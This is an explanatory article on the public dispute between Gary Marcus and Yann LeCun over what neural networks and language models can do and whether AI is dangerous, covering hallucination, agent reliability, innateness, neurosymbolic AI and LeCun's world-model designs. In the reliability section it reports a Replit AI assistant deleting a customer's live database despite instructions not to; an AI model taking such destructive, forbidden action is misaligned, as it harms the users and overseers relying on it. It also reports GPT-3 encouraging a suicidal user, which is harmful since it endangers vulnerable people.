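# Doubting what AI can do and doubting that it is dangerous: the dispute between Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun

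## The two critics and the two kinds of doubt

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who have both had long careers at New York University, have argued in public since 2017 about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how governments should treat it. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and LeCun is a computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind most current AI. Both doubt that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, will reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Marcus nevertheless considers them dangerous and wants governments to regulate them. LeCun thinks fears of AI escaping human control are misplaced, and he opposes rules that would restrict AI research and development.

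### The two men

Marcus, born in 1970, wrote his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the psychologist Steven Pinker. In his early research, he studied why children say "breaked" and "goed", which they seldom hear from adults, to investigate whether the mind works with rules. The question matters for AI because a neural network (a program that tunes its many adjustable numbers, called parameters, on examples) contains no rules that a programmer wrote down. In his first book, *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that explaining the mind requires symbol manipulation as well as networks, and he has said much the same about AI ever since.

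Marcus also co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and later Robust.AI, a robotics company. His books for general readers include *Rebooting AI* (2019, with Ernest Davis) and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), in which he urges the public to press for regulation. When he testified in Congress in May 2023, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, introduced him as an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at NYU, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

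LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and, after a postdoc in Toronto, joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988. He became a professor at NYU in 2003 and joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, according to his Dartmouth College biography, *Yann LeCun*. He founded Meta's AI research laboratory, directed it until 2017, and was the company's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. He kept his post at NYU, where he holds the Jacob T. Schwartz chair in computer science, according to the Courant Institute's *Yann LeCun announced as inaugural Jacob T. Schwartz chair*.

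LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep neural networks. In November 2025 he confirmed that he would leave Meta after 12 years to found a company (The Star, *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup*, 2025). He is now executive chairman of that company, AMI Labs.

Both men have a stake in the dispute. For most of it, LeCun worked for a company that gave away its language models and stood to lose from rules against doing so. Marcus has founded AI companies and built much of his public reputation by criticizing the methods LeCun helped create.

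### Language models, hallucination and reliability

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After a vast number of these steps, the network can produce text. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage, and runs the network again. In the second stage, called post-training, developers adjust the model further so that it answers questions usefully and refuses some requests. Most AI agents, which are systems that act over many steps through tools such as a browser or a command line, are built around an LLM.

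A model built this way can write a fluent sentence that is false, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

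Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. For pretraining, they compare writing a true statement with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when used to sort a test set of half valid statements and half random errors. The bound includes correction terms, which they argue are small for a well-trained model and for questions with many possible wrong answers. A model can't reliably sort statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no mistakes.

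Post-training could in principle remove the problem, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and his co-authors say the problem persists because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing a date at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore teach them to guess. Three of the four co-authors work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so critics of LLMs are not the only people who claim that hallucination has statistical roots. Unlike the harsher critics, Kalai and his co-authors think better scoring would do much to reduce it.

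Hallucination is one form of unreliability. Capability here means whether a system can do a task at all, and reliability means how consistently it does the task correctly. Engineers who test agents measure capability with pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and reliability with pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent attempts at a task, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 99.999%, and its chance of five successes is 59%. For an agent with a 60% success rate, the figures are 99% and 8%. One good demonstration is therefore some evidence of capability but very little evidence of reliability.

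The fullest attempt to measure the gap comes from a group at Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill, and split reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way;
- robustness, or whether performance holds up when a tool fails or a user rephrases the request;
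- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, in the narrow sense of how often the agent breaks set constraints and how much harm follows.

They measured consistency of outcome with the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. An agent that succeeds in every run scores 1, one that succeeds in four out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in half scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the aim was to measure steadiness separately from skill, and a user can plan around a task that an agent never manages.

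The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in two benchmarks. One benchmark has 165 general research tasks; the other has 26 customer-service cases in which the agent can issue refunds or change bookings. Accuracy rose a good deal over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little, moderately in the customer-service cases and barely at all in the research tasks. Within reliability, recent models matched their stated confidence to their results better and broke far fewer constraints, but consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, so the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability may not carry over to other kinds of work.

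How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reads every line, but the Princeton group consider it unacceptable where its output takes effect unchecked. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. They also left safety out of their overall score because, they reasoned, an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

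### Two kinds of doubt

Journalists call both Marcus and LeCun AI skeptics, but the label covers two different opinions. Capability skepticism is doubt that a kind of AI system can do, or will soon do, what its makers claim. Risk skepticism is doubt that present or future AI systems threaten harm serious enough to call for special restraint. That harm could be existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but mass fraud or corrupted elections could also be serious enough.

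Much of the writing on the subject does not separate the two kinds of doubt. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted objections to worrying about AI into six groups. The technical group includes both claims about capability, such as "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "AI Can't Generate Novel Plans", and objections that grant the capability but deny the danger, such as "We Can Always Just Turn it Off" and "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic". He also quotes a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened in 2009. In the same sentence, its members reported doubts about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems.

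Yampolskiy wrote to refute the skeptics, whom he compares to people who deny climate change, and he defines risk skepticism as a departure from the consensus of AI safety researchers. *AI Risk Skepticism*, a later survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), goes further and sorts the skeptics by the kind of mistake they make. This treats skeptics as wrong by definition, when the argument is supposed to settle whether they are. The neutral definition above leaves that question open.

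Neither doubt implies the other. A system may fall far short of human intelligence and still do damage, because people put it in charge of something or use it to deceive. Yampolskiy describes the software of 2021 as below human level in general intelligence but already hazardous in some narrow domains, mostly involving privacy, discrimination, the automation of crime and armed conflict. Someone can also expect AI to surpass people at almost everything and still believe that it will stay under human control. A person can therefore hold either doubt, both or neither, and each of these four positions has a well-known defender.

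Marcus and LeCun hold two of the four positions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, holds the third. In his 2023 Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he described his research as the search for a way to keep power over "entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, holds the fourth. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he predicted a tireless AI tutor for every child and an AI collaborator for every scientist, and dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as a category error.

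| | Sees grave risk | Doubts grave risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts the claims made for capability** | Gary Marcus: LLMs are unreliable, and companies are releasing them widely all the same | Yann LeCun: LLMs are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and talk of catastrophe is misplaced |
| **Expects very great capability** | Stuart Russell: AI will outgrow human power, and nobody yet knows how to keep control of it | Marc Andreessen: AI will transform medicine, science and schooling, and has no will of its own to turn against people |

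The table's two rows do not concern quite the same thing. The doubts in the upper row are about LLMs, while Russell's remark is about AI in the long run and contains no forecast about LLMs. Marcus and LeCun both think that human-level AI is possible by other means. Marcus favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that LeCun's new company plans to build "world models", systems that understand physics and keep a lasting memory. If the table were about whether machines will ever match people, both men would move to the lower row, Marcus to Russell's side and LeCun to Andreessen's, and the upper row would be empty.

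When Marcus or LeCun argues that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, he is making a claim about one method, not predicting when another might succeed. Both men expect something better to replace chatbots, so neither can dismiss the long-run dangers of AI merely by pointing to chatbots' failings. A capability skeptic of this kind needs a separate reason to be a risk skeptic as well.

Marcus and LeCun have come to hold very similar views on LLMs. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, LeCun answered questions about such systems on Twitter. Marcus reprinted the answers in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* and said he would not disagree with a single word. He listed their common ground as LLMs, hype, the limits of scaling (improving a model by making it bigger and feeding it more text) and the need for better ways to handle everyday physics. The list is Marcus's own and the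 piece is partly a joke at LeCun's expense, but nearly all the answers it reprints are LeCun's.

Puzzlingly, this agreement did not carry over to policy. Within a year, both men had testified before US Senate committees. In May 2023 Marcus told senators that the new systems were "going to be destabilizing" and that nobody yet knew whether their benefits would outweigh their risks (*In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*). In September LeCun argued before another committee for the free exchange of research, code and trained models (*Testimony at the U.S. Senate*, Courant Institute, NYU).

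## 2017 to 2021: the quarrel over what neural networks can learn

The public argument between Marcus and LeCun began over how much a machine has to know before it starts learning. They debated the question at New York University on 5 October 2017, with the philosopher David Chalmers as moderator. In its announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness compared their disagreement to the old one between nativists and empiricists about the human mind. Nativists hold that the brain relies on a great deal of inborn machinery for particular jobs, such as language, while empiricists hold that it relies mainly on general mechanisms for learning from experience. Marcus is a nativist about both children and machines, and LeCun is an empiricist.

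### The debate at NYU

Earlier that day Marcus had sent LeCun a list of points on which he believed they agreed, and Marcus later recalled that LeCun quickly accepted it. LeCun's other talks around that time suggest how much they shared. In a lecture that November he said that the field had not worked out some basic principles and that its paradigm was incomplete, according to Vodrahalli's notes in *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (2017). In February 2018 he discussed built-in structure at Stanford with Christopher Manning, a specialist in language processing. Both said that AI still had far to go on memory, planning, knowledge of the world and reasoning in several steps, according to *Deep Learning Structure and Innate Priors* (2018) by Abigail See, who moderated the discussion.

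They disagreed about what to do about it. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus expressed the issue as a formula, cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where a is a system's innate algorithms, r is the formats in which it represents things, k is its innate knowledge and e is its experience. A blank slate would set r and k to zero, limit a to a simple rule for adjusting connections, and leave everything else to e. Marcus wanted much more to be innate, and at the debate he proposed building ten things into AI systems, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. By Marcus's account, when Chalmers pressed LeCun about the list, LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate. This fits what LeCun said at Stanford.

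Marcus based his case partly on biology. Newborn chicks seem to recognize faces, and human infants can keep track of objects very early in life. In 2018, LeCun responded to such evidence by arguing that babies and animals learn some things within minutes or days of birth, so fast that the knowledge looks hardwired.

LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional network, complicates his position because its designer builds in structure before training starts. The same small set of connections scans every part of an image, so whatever the network learns about a circle in the top left corner also applies in the bottom right. Marcus pointed out that LeCun had written in 1989 that networks generalize better the more knowledge their designers build in. At Stanford, LeCun called such structure a "necessary evil". He argued that any built-in assumption would be wrong for some of the data and might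 soon be obsolete, and he thought convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years. He said that a network without this constraint would do just as well after longer training, and that the brain has no inborn convolution yet learns to detect edges much as a convolutional network does. LeCun saw built-in structure as something to remove once machines learned better, while Marcus expected it to stay.

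The best evidence for LeCun's side came from DeepMind, Google's AI company. Its AlphaGo Zero program became the strongest Go player in the world by playing against itself, without studying human games, and DeepMind's researchers wrote that it had started from a blank slate. Marcus replied that they had given it the rules, the layout of the board and a method of searching trees of possible moves, and had arranged its convolutional layers to suit Go. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had much less built in. Marcus assumed, without testing this, that the Atari program could not have mastered Go, and concluded that the extra structure explained part of AlphaGo Zero's success. He also admitted that his positive argument was weaker, since nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many problems.

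### Ten limits of deep learning

The debate and the dinner afterwards were friendly. Relations soured on 2 January 2018, when Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, dominated AI research by then. Marcus compared it to a power screwdriver, an excellent tool but not enough to build a whole house. He did not want to abandon deep learning, but he argued that AI would need other tools as well to reach general intelligence.

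Marcus listed ten limits. Deep networks need thousands or millions of examples, whereas a person can learn a new concept from a definition. He defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and readers know at once whether they have one. What a network learns carries over poorly to a slightly different task. Networks treat a sentence as a flat string of words, whereas linguists see clauses nested inside clauses, and they struggle to infer what a text leaves unstated. Even their developers can't easily tell why they give a particular answer. Developers also have no simple way to supply them with things people already know, such as Newton's laws. Networks pick up correlations without representing causes, and they do best where the rules never change, as in Go. They are also easy to fool. Researchers had made networks mistake lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs.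 Finally, engineers can't guarantee how a network will behave in new circumstances, which makes it risky to build into a larger system.

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". Marcus was describing the systems of 2018 and had no proof that the limits were permanent. But he thought many of them had the same cause, which he had first noticed twenty years earlier. He argued that networks were good at interpolation, which means handling new cases that lie among the training examples, but bad at extrapolation, which means handling cases outside the range those examples cover. Researchers now usually describe poor extrapolation as failure outside the training distribution.

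### The network that could not copy 15

Marcus's clearest illustration is a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy a number (f(x) = x). Each network had one input node and one output node for each binary digit. With four digits, the nodes stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 12 is 1100 and 15 is 1111. Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary, and then tested them on both even and odd numbers.

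| Number | Digits in | Used in training? | Digits out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1100 | Yes | 1100 (12) |
| 6 | 0110 | No | 0110 (6) |
| 15 | 1111 | No | 1110 (14) |

The networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on all the odd ones. Adding layers or extra nodes in the middle of the network did not help.

The failure results from how such a network learns. Back-propagation, the standard training method, changes each connection by an amount proportional to the activity of the node where the connection starts, multiplied by an error signal from the node where it ends. The last input node is off for every even number, so its activity is zero and the connections leading out of it keep their random starting values. The correct value for the last output node is 0 in every training example, so training pushes that node toward 0 whatever the other digits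 are. When given 1111, the network copies the first three digits, as it was trained to do, but outputs 0 for the last. It has learned separate connections for each output digit, and nothing in its design applies what it learned about the 2s column to the 1s column.

"Copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit every training example equally well, so in one sense the network made no mistake. Training on more even numbers would not show which rule was right. Most people would choose the first because they can already think of a number as a thing to copy. When the data fit two rules, something other than the data has to determine which one a learner adopts, so the example bears on the NYU debate as well as on the limits of learning.

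A defender of deep learning could address the problem by adding odd numbers to the training set, or by making all the digits share one set of connections, as convolution does for the parts of an image, so that learning to copy one digit means learning to copy them all. Marcus acknowledged that convolution solves a class of problems like his, but objected that it solves only that class and that no general remedy existed.

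A three-layer network from 1997 is weak evidence about the much larger ones of 2018, so Marcus also cited newer experiments. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen systems that answer questions about a passage of text, and found that inserting a misleading sentence into the passage cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%. When researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle in the Atari game Breakout, a system trained on the original game could no longer play well. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks trained on language did well when the test differed little from the training but failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways. These results made it hard to dismiss the problem as a quirk of old networks, though they could not show that every future network would have it.

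### LeCun's reply

LeCun called the paper "mostly wrong". Part of his reasoning appears in a report by the AI news site Synced, *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label every training example with the right answer. Deep networks can also learn without labels. A system might try to predict each next frame of a video, for example, and correct itself by comparing its prediction with the actual frame. If the need for labeled data comes from supervised training, it is not a limit of deep learning itself. LeCun also said that the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had ever made was "exactly zero".

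The charge of confusion was not quite fair, since Marcus's paper has a section on learning without labels and discusses LeCun's work on video. Marcus thought such systems would still need a great deal of data and would still lack explicit variables, which his copying network needed. LeCun was more justified in saying that a critic should not treat the current dominant method as the whole field.

Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, made a more detailed case, which LeCun endorsed, saying "Tom is exactly right". Dietterich objected to Marcus's description of deep learning as matching inputs to outputs. A translation network takes in a sentence, stores a representation of it and then produces the sentence in another language, and it did this better than any system built on symbols. He described deep learning as a new style of programming, whose practitioners were still discovering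 reusable parts such as convolution and memory units. On this view, networks could not do certain things in January 2018 because nobody had yet found the parts they needed. Later that year, Dietterich noted that nobody had proved any formal limit on deep learning. Marcus, writing in Nautilus, conceded this but insisted that the experimental evidence pointed to one.

The broader reply, that more data and better architectures would close the gap, has force, because training data that cover enough cases turn many problems of extrapolation into problems of interpolation. Marcus accepted this for closed tasks such as recognizing speech but doubted it for the open world, where new situations keep arising. By 2021 companies were testing the idea at great expense with language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI had published a study showing that predictions of the next word improved steadily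 with scale. In a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, Marcus said that this showed progress only on the measure the researchers had chosen to plot. He said no comparable curve showed machines getting closer to a reliable representation of meaning, or to a household robot that could cook dinner and mind the children.

By then the two men's slogans had become hard to tell apart. In a tweet of 26 November 2018, reproduced in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018), LeCun wrote that something was obviously missing, that the interesting question was what, and that deep learning would be "part of the solution". Marcus had been saying the same since 2012. But LeCun defined deep learning very broadly, as gradient-based learning of non-linear functions. That covers almost any system that learns by small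 corrections to its errors, even one with a good deal of built-in structure. The tweet therefore did not settle their real disagreement, which was over whether to build in symbols.

### Neurosymbolic AI

A symbol in this sense is a token that stands for something and that a program can handle by rule. From "P implies Q" and "not Q", a program can infer "not P", whatever P and Q stand for. In the equation x = y + 2, it can assign any number to y, a step called binding, and then work out x. Almost all ordinary software works this way. A symbolic program for Marcus's copying task needs one line, "output equals input", which works for 15 as well as for 12 because it applies to whatever number the variable holds. Early AI research relied almost entirely on symbols, with disappointing results. The programs were brittle, and nobody could write enough rules to recognize a face or a spoken word.

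In the neurosymbolic systems that Marcus favored, networks would handle perception, and symbolic machinery would handle reasoning and abstract knowledge. He gave an example in an interview, Synced's *AI Hasn't Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019). On a video call he could see two tiny images of himself in the interviewer's glasses. The images looked like him, but he knew that there was only one of him and that people are not that small, so he concluded that they were reflections of a screen. A network trained to label faces would recognize him, but working out that the images were reflections would take knowledge about glasses, reflections and the size of people. Marcus said he did not think the kind of system he wanted existed yet, but he counted AlphaGo Zero as a step toward it because it combined a deep network with a symbolic search through possible moves.

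Marcus developed the proposal in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), when language models were growing fast. He argued that larger collections of text would not by themselves produce what he called cognitive models, explicit and updatable descriptions of the world that a system can reason about. Expecting them to emerge that way was "like waiting for a miracle", he wrote in a passage he quotes in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022). He wanted researchers to work directly on how to build such models, update them and reason from them. He recalls that when he first made the point in 2019, LeCun accused him of fighting a rear-guard battle.

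LeCun's resistance to symbols went back to at least 2015, when he, Hinton and Bengio ended a review of deep learning in *Nature* by calling for new methods to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors, which are long lists of numbers. His objection to innate structure applies to symbols too, because a programmer who writes down symbols and rules has to decide in advance which categories matter, and the world will not always fit them. LeCun wanted machines to learn their structure from the environment, including any structure they used for reasoning. At Stanford he mentioned work by Léon Bottou on networks whose output has the same form as their input, so that they can apply one step after another in a chain. He also thought language, Marcus's favorite subject, was less important than Marcus did. He said it was "not that complicated" and that orangutans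 were nearly as intelligent as people without it.

Marcus could explain why symbols would help, but he had no working system that beat deep networks across a wide range of tasks. On Twitter, LeCun told him to stop making a career of criticism without offering practical alternatives. He then conceded that a critic need not have an alternative, but said that only someone who proposed a solution could claim credit for it. But LeCun himself had no working example of a network that had learned to reason as he hoped. Bengio's views were closer to Marcus's than LeCun's were. When Bengio and Marcus debated in Montreal in December 2019, they found common ground on hybrid systems and differed mostly over terminology and the history of the methods, according to AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020).

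### What they said about danger

The quarrel was not yet about regulation, and in these years neither man was much afraid of superintelligent machines. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. They argued that humans have this drive because of how they evolved, and that machines have no such history. If this argument is right, it holds for a machine of any intelligence, so LeCun's lack of fear did not depend on his view that AI was missing something.

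Marcus was calm about superintelligence for a different reason. His 2018 paper mentioned "apocalyptic" fears only to say that they still seemed to belong to science fiction. His largest fear then was that researchers might keep refining one limited kind of model and never look for a better one. He also worried that inflated promises would lead to another "AI winter", a collapse in funding like that of the 1970s. *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) highlighted this warning.

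A year later, Synced asked him which current concern about AI troubled him most, and he gave a different answer. He said people would rely on unreliable systems for tasks ranging from screening job applications to controlling weapons. A method that is right 80% of the time and makes bizarre errors otherwise does little harm when it tags photographs. A home robot with the same error rate could knock a candle onto a table and set the house on fire. He expected accidents and deaths from driverless cars if companies put them on the road too early.

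This was the theme of *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Ernest Davis about how to build machines that people can trust. Marcus told Synced that the answer revolved around giving machines enough common sense to think through the likely consequences of their actions. He now worried about AI's risks because he doubted its abilities. A system that fails outside its training distribution is dangerous wherever unfamiliar situations arise and mistakes do serious harm, and he saw a different kind of AI as the solution to both problems.

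By November 2021 Marcus had grown more pessimistic about AI's effects. He told the Carnegie Council that he did not know whether its net contribution so far had been positive. He described a trial of GPT-3 for suicide prevention in which a user asked whether to kill himself and the system replied, "I think you should." He said developers could only patch the problem because the model had no internal representation that would let them rule out such answers. He also blamed Facebook's newsfeed, which chooses posts to keep people clicking, for spreading disinformation and dividing society, and said governments needed to step in.

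His view of long-term risk had changed much less. The harms he described in 2021 came from systems that understood too little or from companies that ignored the consequences of their products, and his warning to senators in 2023 was also about the new systems then coming into use. His estimate of the damage that unintelligent machines could do had changed between 2018 and 2021, as had his readiness to ask governments to limit it.

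## 2022: both men doubt large language models

In 2022 Marcus and LeCun each explained why bigger language models would not be enough for human-level AI. Marcus made his case in March in an essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). LeCun mocked the title and co-wrote a reply, but in September he told an interviewer that models like OpenAI's GPT-3 lacked essential pieces. The two men had different pieces in mind, and they soon quarreled over who had first noticed that something was missing.

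### Marcus's wall

Marcus aimed the essay mainly at Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. More broadly, he argued against the belief in scaling, which OpenAI's study of next-word prediction had encouraged.

Besides questioning what the study measured, Marcus argued that the trend it reported was only an observation and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He thought it was already failing on the qualities that mattered. DeepMind had trained models larger than GPT-3 and found that size helped less with truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense. Google researchers had concluded that bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. Marcus inferred that deep learning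 was "perhaps" approaching a point of diminishing returns, a more cautious claim than his title made.

Marcus illustrated the problem with a test that he and Ernest Davis had given GPT-3. They asked the model to continue a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. The text was fluent, but it apparently didn't reflect the everyday fact that both juices are harmless.

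Marcus's evidence for symbols came from a contest that Facebook had helped to launch, in which programs played the 1987 dungeon game NetHack. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry 3 to 1. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so players can't memorize the layouts, and Marcus suspected that the networks lost for this reason. His guess was reasonable, but it was based on only one game, and he had no experiment that isolated the cause.

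Marcus used spell checking as an example of how rules and learning can work together. Old spell checkers applied rules about likely mistakes, such as swapped letters, while newer ones learn from logs of how users correct themselves. Google Search uses both methods, and it can turn "cleopxjqco" into "Cleopatra" although hardly anyone has typed that before. Marcus also thought symbols could make AI safer, because engineers can prove things more easily about a symbolic program than about a neural network.

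### Hurdles or walls

LeCun replied in June with *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* written with Jacob Browning, a philosopher in NYU's computer science department. They described the history of neural networks as a series of problems that seemed insurmountable but were later solved. In the 1960s networks could not learn non-linear functions, until back-propagation solved that problem in the 1980s. They were then hard to train, and later they lacked data and computing power. After 2012 critics complained that they needed too many hand-labeled examples, and systems such as GPT-3, which learn without labels, removed that need. Browning and LeCun expected networks to overcome their difficulties with symbolic reasoning too.

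They admitted that current systems were unreliable. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E could draw a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in glasses and a tropical shirt, but when they asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, they sometimes got a pink beagle or a squirrel in the harness. They wrote that Marcus took such mistakes as proof that the system has no grasp of how the parts of a sentence fit together. They thought the system had partly learned this skill and could get better at it.

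Browning and LeCun granted that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but denied that programmers have to build the ability in. They argued that people invented symbols to coordinate joint activities and learn to use them, so a network might learn too. They also objected to adding a ready-made symbolic module because it is not differentiable. A strict rule either applies or does not, so the small adjustments by which a network learns usually change nothing, and the training program cannot determine which way to adjust. They conceded that nobody could build human-like intelligence "just by scaling up".

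Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that they had misread him, and that he had never said deep learning could make no further progress, only that it was the wrong tool for some jobs. He had written in 2001 that symbol manipulation might be learned, though he thought it unlikely. In his view, a network that learned to use symbols would still be a hybrid. He also distrusted the argument from deep learning's past progress, noting that start-up valuations had also kept rising before they fell. He wrote that networks had struggled with the same few things for decades, and that Google's new mathematical model Minerva, which scored 50% on a hard high-school exam, still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers.

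Browning and LeCun had good reason to warn against assuming that failures would be permanent, but past successes could not show that the same methods would produce the next one. Marcus's examples came from the systems of 2022 and could not establish the limits of every possible network. Still, LeCun had moved closer to Marcus's view. In 2015 he had co-signed a call to replace rule-based symbol manipulation, but by 2022 he called symbol manipulation necessary. Christopher Manning, who had discussed innate structure with LeCun at Stanford in 2018, said he sensed "some evolution" in LeCun's position.

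### LeCun's architecture

LeCun set out his own plan on 27 June in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). He asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do, and how they could learn to plan. He proposed a design for a complete agent with six modules: perception, short-term memory, a world model, a cost module, an actor that proposes actions, and a configurator that adjusts the others to the task at hand.

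The world model predicts what will happen next. Given the state of the world at time t and an action the agent is considering, it estimates the state at t + 1:

s(t + 1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s is the state, a is the action and f is a function that a neural network learns. LeCun thinks the network should learn this function mostly by watching, since people and animals learn much of what they know about objects without acting on them.

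The cost module scores how bad a state is for the agent. LeCun fixed one part in advance, the intrinsic cost, which he compared to discomfort. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. In ZDNET's September interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he gave the example of nine-month-old babies who want to stand up. He said the satisfaction of standing is hardwired, while babies learn how to do it. He later claimed that fixed costs could also keep such machines safe. Marcus pointed out that a hardwired cost module and six built-in parts are a good deal of innate structure, and he asked why LeCun objected to building in symbols.

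When the agent plans, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module adds up the costs. The agent then alters the sequence to lower the total and repeats the calculation until it finds a good plan. LeCun borrowed the method from engineers who calculated rocket trajectories around 1960. They had a model of how thrust changed the rocket's position, and a cost equal to its distance from the target, so they could improve a series of commands before launch. Planning doesn't change the network, so LeCun calls it inference rather than learning. He regards it as a simple form of reasoning.

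A world model must learn from video and other sensory data, which raises a problem that text does not. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its finite vocabulary, but a black-and-white image of only ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30, which is too many for any program to list. Researchers can still train a network to guess the next frame, and LeCun promoted such methods until about 2020. He gave up on them because of the results, which he told ZDNET had been "a complete failure".

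LeCun's replacement is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose x is a stretch of video and y is what comes next. One network, an encoder, turns x into a list of numbers that represents it, and another does the same for y. A third network, the predictor, estimates the representation of y from the representation of x. Training reduces the distance between this estimate and the actual representation, and the system never has to generate y pixel by pixel.

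This encourages the encoders to drop whatever they can't predict. A self-driving car needs to anticipate other cars, cyclists and a child running after a ball. A system that predicts pixels would devote much of its effort to background details, such as leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond, whereas a JEPA can leave them out. LeCun's design also stacks JEPAs in layers, with detailed short-term predictions at the bottom and vaguer long-term ones at the top. In a later conversation, *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) compared the idea to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule.

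JEPA has its own weakness, called collapse. If both encoders produce the same numbers for every input, the predictor is never wrong and the system has learned nothing. One remedy, VICReg, forces each number in the representation to vary between inputs and penalizes duplication among the numbers. But it detects duplication only when the numbers are linearly correlated. If two numbers trace out a spiral, a position along the curve determines both, but their correlation may be zero, so VICReg treats them as separate pieces of information. LeCun acknowledged that researchers had only rough ways of measuring how much information a representation holds.

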